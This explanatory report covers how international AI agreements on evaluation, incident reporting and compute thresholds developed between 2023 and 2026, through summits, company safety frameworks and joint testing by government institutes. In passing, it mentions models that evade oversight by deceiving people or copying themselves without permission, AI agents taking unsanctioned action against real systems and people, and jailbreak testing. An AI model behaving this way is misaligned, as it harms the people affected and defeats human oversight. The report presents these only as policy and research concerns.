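# How international AI agreements on evaluation, incident reporting and compute thresholds develop from one round to the next

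## What is a round of AI agreements, and how can rounds be compared?

International AI agreements are commitments that governments, and in some cases companies, make to one another about how they will develop, test or use artificial intelligence. Most agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, date from 2023 or later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) links the increase in activity to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The initiatives it lists include summits in the UK, South Korea and France, a G7 code of conduct and a Council of Europe treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

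International AI agreements tend to come in series. A round is one agreement or negotiated outcome in a series where the same parties, or an overlapping group, return to the same subject. For example, the Seoul summit of May 2024 was the second round of a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Rounds are hard to compare because the parties can change from one to the next, and the outcome can be a treaty, a declaration or a few sentences in two press releases. Whether early rounds are easier to agree than later ones depends on who promised what, how much the promise changed, and how "easier" is defined.

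### Three kinds of promise

Natorski (2025) reviews several schemes for sorting AI governance efforts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. One of them distinguishes international agreements from industry self-governance and from domestic rules with effects abroad. The distinction is useful because different people can complain when each kind of promise fails.

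In a promise between states, a government answers to other governments. Examples are the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the US-China dialogue, though the dialogue has only two parties and the classic definition of multilateralism requires at least three. In a promise from a company to a government, the company accepts duties that no treaty places on its home state. Examples are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the safety commitments that developers signed at Seoul.

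A domestic law contains no promise to foreigners. It matters internationally because other states copy it, or because companies find it simpler to follow the strictest law everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies places that host no frontier developer and describes them as regional rule-makers whose neighbours copy their instruments. When companies follow the strictest law everywhere, it is known as the Brussels effect, and the standard example is the EU's data protection law. Firms rebuilt their data systems to European standards and then had no economic reason to run a weaker version elsewhere.

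Researchers disagree about whether AI law will spread in the same way. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that it will not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only in Europe. They also report the reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. The first argument includes an exception for frontier models, because safety rules may eventually require changes to the model.

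Domestic laws, such as a Californian statute, do not count as rounds because foreign governments do not negotiate them. Later rounds can still adopt their wording and numbers.

### Evaluation, incident reporting and compute thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. EU law requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Schwab and colleagues found no such binding duty on model developers in any of the other nineteen jurisdictions they examined.

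States usually make milder commitments to each other. Before the US and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side gives up much in such an exchange, because describing a test method reveals almost nothing about any particular model. Both sides also have reason to want better methods. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing a prompt's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK's own testing institute does not regard evaluations as able to certify that a system is safe.

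An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, though each law and agreement defines the term differently. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the bill with EU law, which found that this category has no direct EU counterpart. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses.

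The recipient of such a report learns that a system failed, and often how. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A government that passed such a record to a rival would give it evidence of weakness. It might still want to share the record if the rival would otherwise mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

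A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a model, a training run or a computer cluster falls under a rule. For training, the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the count covers the whole run. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model counts as carrying "systemic risk" and its developer takes on extra duties. An order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

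Neither rule prohibited anyone from training a model, but some proposals would. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge that would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. States with frontier developers would give up much more by accepting such a ban than states without them, because they would give up a possible lead over their competitors.

So the typical duty becomes harder for governments from one subject to the next, from sharing methods to admitting failures to accepting limits. This order may not hold in particular cases. A government may well find it harder to hand over the test results of an unreleased model than to announce that a training run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

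### Depth and breadth

Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties act differently from how they would have acted without it. The idea comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, who were responding to scholars impressed by how well states keep their treaties. They compared those scholars to a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district lost 75 percent of theirs and still make few mistakes at concerts. She has not checked whether the orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to join, so full compliance may only mean that the parties promised what they were going to do anyway.

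Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest two crude substitutes, the situation when the agreement was signed and the trend in the years before it. Both are usable for AI. Scholefield and colleagues point out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already report testing their models for some dangerous capabilities. A new pledge to run such tests would have little depth for those four companies, but possibly considerable depth for a firm that has never run one.

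Breadth is how many states or companies take part, and whether those that matter most are among them. An accord can be strong on one of these measures and weak on the other. An accord among all twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped would have many parties, but its members would have no frontier developer under their direct control. A US-China accord would cover most frontier AI development with only two parties.

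A broad agreement can also be shallow. In November 2026 the leaders of the 21 economies in APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum that includes both the United States and China, issued a text of 23 points. Observers had expected AI regulation to be one of the themes that China, as host, would push hardest. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) found that, on AI, the text only praised the forum's efforts to advance the discussion. This seems to require no member to do anything differently.

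### How legal a commitment is

Most AI governance is soft law, meaning declarations, pledges and guidelines that are not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues surveyed how twenty jurisdictions address risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen address at least three of these four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

A simple split between binding and non-binding texts hides a lot, however. The standard finer scale comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, and it has three dimensions:

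- **Obligation:** whether the parties are legally bound. It runs from an unconditional duty, through escape clauses and mere exhortation, down to an explicit statement that nobody intends to be bound.
- **Precision:** whether the rule says clearly what conduct it requires. At the bottom of this dimension, no one can determine whether a party has complied.
- **Delegation:** whether a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret, apply or extend the rules. A mere forum for negotiations is the lowest step.

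Each dimension can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding.

The US-China agreement of September 2026 and the part of the EU's 2024 AI Act on general-purpose models are examples from opposite ends of the scale. ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) printed the wording of the US-China agreement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The AI Act is a law for companies, but it also came out of a negotiation among member states.

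| Text and clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China: a dialogue on risks and benefits | Low | Low: almost any conversation complies | Low: a forum for talks |
| US-China: next exchange in November 2026 | Low | High: anyone can check the calendar | None |
| US-China: a channel for AI incidents | Low | Low: the clause does not define an incident | None |
| EU: definition of a general-purpose model | High | Medium: "significant generality" takes judgement | High: regulator and courts |
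| EU: line at 10²⁵ FLOP | High | High | High: regulator can revise the figure |
| EU: duty to evaluate the largest models | High | Medium: the state of the art moves | High: regulator supervises |

Some of these scores are debatable. International practice presumes that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, which could justify a higher score for the US-China text. However, Abbott and colleagues cite the US State Department's manual, under which vague undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be bound. The two governments also published separate versions of the text. The US version has the next exchange taking place "by" November 2026 and the Chinese version "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the US version.

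An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Even the European FLOP figure is ambiguous, because experts disagree about whether to count computation that developers use on a model after its main training run.

A high score does not prove that an agreement is deep, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left the content of rules and compliance with them out of their scale. They observe that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. The AI Act scores near the top, but Anton Leicht, a critic whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement have weakened it against frontier developers.

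Abbott and colleagues also took no position on whether agreements become more legal with time. In their examples, the rules on the ozone layer hardened, the legal level of the whaling regime stayed roughly constant while its content changed, and the rules on currencies loosened with the move from fixed to floating exchange rates.

### What "easier" can mean

A claim that early agreements are easier than later ones can mean at least four things. The parties may need less time to agree, more of them may sign, they may find the agreement less burdensome to keep, or they may keep it more faithfully.

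These measures disagree in the case of the United States and China. Their presidents met again in Shenzhen within eight weeks of the September agreement. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The short gap suggests that the second round was easy, and the number of signatories had not changed. But the second agreement seems to demand more, since a rule on military operations limits what armed forces may do and an exchange of views does not. Compliance is also harder to judge, because anyone can find out whether two delegations met, but an outsider can hardly tell how much a commander left to software. If both militaries meant to keep humans involved anyway, the agreement demanded nothing new of them, and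 perfect compliance would not show that it had any effect.

A more demanding duty on one subject can also be easier to check than a less demanding duty on another. A ban above a compute threshold would be the most demanding of the three typical duties, but computing power is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so it is easier to detect and count than an incident that a company or ministry prefers to keep quiet.

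### Main rounds, 2023 to December 2026

The latest entry with an outcome, and the vaguest, is Trump's statement to reporters on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would take place.

| Date | Forum | Parties | Subject | Legally binding? |
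|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 members | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | No |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Participating states, including the US and China | Risks of frontier AI | No |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Participating states; AI companies | Safety testing; company safety commitments | No |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention (opened for signature) | Member and non-member states | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify |
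| Sept 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact | UN members | Digital technology, including AI | No |
| Nov 2024 | International network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Shared testing methods | No |
| Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Participating states, without the US and UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No |
| Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Participating states | Access to AI and its benefits | No |
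| Sept 2026 | US-China summit, Washington | US, China | AI dialogue; incident channel | No |
| Nov 2026 | APEC summit, Shenzhen | 21 economies | Praise for discussions on AI | No |
| Nov 2026 | US-China meeting, Shenzhen | US, China | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | No published text |
| Dec 2026 (planned) | G20 summit, Miami | G20 members; US-China meeting expected | No AI outcome yet | n/a |

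## What did each AI summit add to the one before?

The summits that began at Bletchley Park are the clearest series of rounds on frontier AI. The organisers planned them as a series. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), published during the first summit, mentioned a second in South Korea within six months and another in France about a year later. India hosted the fourth in February 2026.

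The EU signed at every summit, but the United States and China both signed only at Bletchley and in New Delhi.

| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries (first count) | 28 | 10 leaders; 27 ministers | 58 | 86 |
| US signed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China signed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Mainly the developers' responsibility | Governments plan to share test data and write guidelines | Nothing | Voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
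| AI incidents | Nothing | Joint monitoring as a possible step | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thresholds | Nothing | Proposals due before Paris | Nothing | Nothing |

### Bletchley described the problem

The Bletchley Declaration mostly describes risks. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also records that New Zealand joined in October 2024.

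The Bletchley Declaration gives the main duty for evaluation to the developers of unusually powerful AI systems. It says they have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments also put evaluation metrics and testing tools on their own agenda, but set no date. The declaration has no clause on incidents or thresholds.

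*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a UK government paper for the summit, proposed that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. Governments first signed a text that included the idea six months later.

In the Bletchley declaration, governments agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They met as planned, and in November 2024 governments started a network of AI safety institutes, which is at least close to what the declaration described. In a side agreement at Bletchley, four developers had agreed to open their systems for testing before release. But by late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms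 make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Seoul added tasks and a deadline

Governments signed three texts at Seoul, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement.

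Compared with Bletchley, the ministers' list of signatories gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, Ireland and China. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, welcomed China's participation in the discussions but did not explain why China had not signed.

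Governments took on more of the work themselves this time. The ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries. They planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets between their institutes, and to jointly write guidelines for safety testing. The leaders' Statement of Intent contains the first mention of incidents in the series. It lists "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps that cooperation "may include", so governments are not obliged to do it.

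The ministers' most specific undertaking was a plan to collaborate with companies, civil society and academics "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their ambition was to develop proposals for consideration before the summit in France.

The ministers gave two examples of what might count as severe: a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These are thresholds of risk and capability, and the statement contains no figure for computing power.

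The announcements made the ministers' promise on risk thresholds sound firmer than it was. According to the British press release, countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly went further with its headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. But the ministers did not call the thresholds "shared", and they promised to work on proposals, not to adopt any. A government could therefore meet the commitment by attending some meetings and circulating a draft.

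### Paris left the thresholds to experts

The full statement from the Paris summit contains nothing on thresholds, model evaluations or incidents (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they pledged to keep addressing were those to information integrity. Most of the statement deals with access to AI, jobs, energy use and a new platform for AI in the public interest.

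Some work on thresholds did take place in Paris, at a lower level. The UK AI Security Institute and the AI unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, brought together experts from AI companies, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes their discussion.

The US aviation regulator sets a precise threshold. Failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could produce such a number for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

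The experts in Paris also had no settled method for translating between the two kinds of threshold the Seoul ministers had asked for. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, which developers and governments can test. A risk threshold concerns how likely and how severe a harm would be, which also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards surround it. Ministers had hoped to have proposals by the end of the Paris meeting, but it ended with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

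A separate working group on governance met for seven months before the summit, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it aimed to find points of consensus to map what AI governance needs. Safety frameworks were one of several topics.

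Two other tasks from Seoul fared better, and neither required governments to agree on how much risk is too much. The international scientific report on AI safety that ministers had asked for came out in January 2025, just before the summit, and the network of institutes was already running.

The Paris signatories left rather little for the next summit to build on. They reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, both of which the General Assembly set up later in 2025. They listed a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum and two conferences as other follow-up. They did not list the next AI summit, in India, although India co-chaired the Paris meeting.

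### The American and British refusal

Many more countries signed at Paris than at Seoul. The first list of signatories had 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later counted 61 countries. Of the 58 countries on the first list, 36 had not taken part at Bletchley. Six countries that had taken part there were missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United States and the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit. ThePrint reported that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign.

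The two governments gave different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States came closest to explaining its refusal in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Natorski, citing a press report, attributes both refusals to the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" AI. That may be right about the American refusal, but it does not match the reasons Britain gave.

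The texts provide some support for the British complaint. The Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and the Seoul ministers had named chemical and biological weapons. The Paris statement includes none of these concerns. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note that the text covers only civil uses of AI, as was the approach at earlier summits. That limit therefore cannot explain a new objection.

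The American complaint is harder to connect to the text, because the Paris statement places no duty on any developer. If the US government objected to regulation, it probably had in mind the EU's laws or the direction it thought other signatories were taking, more than anything the statement would have required of it.

### New Delhi brought everyone back

A year later the US and the UK both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It was released late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. By March 2026 the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), put the total at 91. China endorsed it too, and so did Russia, which according to Natorski has consistently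 opposed AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly.

The declaration's wording helps explain why so many could agree to it. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) printed the full text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" more than fifteen times. It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that Natorski thinks kept the US and UK from signing the Paris text.

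The declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. The "Secure and Trusted AI" theme is closest to the old agenda. Under it, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone to use. A country with little testing capacity might find the platform useful, but governments don't have to contribute to it and developers don't have to run its tests.

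The Seoul promise on thresholds is missing from the New Delhi text as well. The Paris signatories had at least referred to the commitments made at earlier summits, but the New Delhi text mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul. No government formally withdrew the promise, but after its February 2025 deadline it no longer appeared in anything the summits produced.

The signatories in New Delhi set no specific task for the next round. They looked forward to "continued cooperation" but named no date, body or product. Switzerland has said it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The New Delhi text does not oblige participants in Geneva to return to evaluation, incidents or thresholds.

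### What companies promised at Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding document of the series. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu AI signed even though China did not sign the governments' texts at the summit.

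Under the wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models come to them
- explain how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds
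- lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, including, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
- keep investing in its ability to do all this
- assign internal responsibility and resources for it
- report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit
- explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in its assessments

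The companies promised to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework before the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. They could change their approach later if they made the change public and gave reasons.

On Abbott and colleagues' scale, this voluntary text is low on obligation and very low on delegation, because no outside body decides whether a company has complied. But it is more precise than anything the governments signed, since anyone can check whether a document exists by a given date. The companies also wrote that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

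One clause called for the companies' thresholds to "align with relevant international agreements" that their home governments had joined. Governments never agreed on thresholds, so each company set its own.

### Who published a framework

The American firms NVIDIA and Magic and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax joined after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added the four to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty.

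The number of frameworks grew quickly as the deadline approached. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed three frameworks in August 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list apparently from early 2025, has eleven. Seven signatories had published nothing by then. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) has twelve frameworks, and NVIDIA's is the only addition.

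About ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework that METR counted. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, although METR points to an article on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror the Seoul ones.

It is hard to tell how much of this the Seoul promise caused. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have kept theirs anyway. The deadline seems a more likely reason for companies such as Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver, which published theirs in the months before Paris. If it was the reason, this is one of the few cases in the series where a commitment changed what somebody did.

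The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test. It checked the original sixteen signatories against every component of the promise and found that ten had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, which both had a document on METR's list. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The group also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, although it credited several with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models.

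### What reviewers found in the frameworks

Of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. These were partly different companies, and only six had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Lacking a capability threshold is not automatically a breach, because the Seoul text allows companies to define their thresholds by something other than capability, but it makes no similar allowance for the promise to stop.

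The thresholds also differ between companies. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" level begins when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The comparable level in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered significant help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's covers meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one. A model might therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also acknowledges that thresholds vary between frameworks.

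*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Their criticisms bear directly on the Seoul wording. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a model has breached such a threshold, although the companies had said this should be possible. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Plans in case people lose control of a model mostly described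 research still to be done.

These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul promise, because the criteria cover much more than the companies agreed to. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field, that scoring involves judgement, and that a document may not reflect what a company does in practice. However, they found that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Much of the weakness is therefore in practices that at least one developer has already shown to be possible.

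### Later revisions, and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies have since revised their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some new versions were less specific or less demanding than the old ones, with no clear justification. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Under the Seoul text, companies were supposed to give public reasons in such cases.

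The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version that dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

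Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer does not make the world safer if the others carry on, because the careful company falls behind and less careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious, and the revision also fits the clause in the Seoul text that lets approaches change, since Anthropic announced and explained it.

Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had made the case against such clauses, warning that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors can all lower their standards together. Each company can point to another that has not stopped. A pledge to pause also puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when a rival is close behind, so an exception for that situation removes much of the pledge's effect. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold has no exception for competition.

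Both sides of this dispute involve work the governments left undone. If one company cannot safely stop alone, a threshold that applied to all of them would help, and the ministers at Seoul had said they would start working towards roughly that. Anthropic's change of policy is also significant because the company had the highest score in both independent reviews.

### Deeper at first, then broader

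Between Bletchley and Seoul, the agreements became somewhat deeper. Governments moved from describing risks to planning joint work with a deadline, and companies promised to limit themselves. China signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. From Seoul to New Delhi, the number of countries roughly tripled, and the subject moved from severe risks to access, development and investment.

The governments' texts therefore fit the idea that agreements attract more signatories when they demand less, but four rounds are too few to prove it. Each summit had a different host with its own priorities, and China may have stayed out of the Seoul texts for reasons unrelated to thresholds. Undemanding texts also don't reliably win broad support. The Paris statement demanded little, and the US still refused to sign it.

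In September 2024, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reasonably expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate a system of evaluations. He sketched how an international agency could grow out of them, with the summits developing safeguards and compliance checks following. The next two summits took place within about that interval, but neither produced a safeguard that an agency could check.

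The companies' promise has lasted longer, mainly because lawmakers adopted it. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A court would have very little to enforce if a company wrote that it "may consider pausing".

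## How far have governments got with testing AI models together?

The government bodies that test advanced AI models, often called AI safety institutes, kept working on part of the Seoul agenda as the summits moved away from severe risks. Ten of them formed a network in November 2024. They have since run joint tests and agreed in some detail on how to carry out the simpler ones, but they have no agreement on which models they may test. For the most capable models, that depends on the developer and, since 2026, also on the US government.

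### The network and its members

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after leaders signed the Seoul Statement of Intent on safety science. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) presents the network as building on the Seoul text.

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All except Kenya had signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy had also signed, but they take part only through the Commission. The list was unchanged in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

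### What the new names changed

Britain's AI Safety Institute was the first to change its name, becoming the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes the institute's new focus as serious risks with security implications, along with crime. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test frontier models, and still lists testing leading systems before their release as part of its work.

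The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the second change came after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

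American testing also continued after the first of these changes. In May 2026 three more developers agreed to give the centre early access to their models, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

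Changes unrelated to the centre's name probably mattered more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Some of its work still reaches the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that in October the company Scale AI announced a chemistry test it had developed with the centre and described how about 30 models had done on its 600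 questions.

The network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In 2024 the founders said they would suggest solutions to AI risks "in order to minimize harm". *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's press release on the change, discusses measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, but it may have made little difference to the joint tests, which had been mostly about methods from the start.

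### Three joint exercises

The network published its first joint exercise at the San Francisco launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented things when asked to answer from a given text. Small differences in method and in how the model was optimised could change the scores, so two governments can report different results for the same model without either having made a mistake.

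The second exercise appeared on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

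The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers.

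The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated grader's reliability also varied. The testers concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human reviewers. Without these, a low score in Telugu could result from a clumsy translation as easily as from a weak safeguard.

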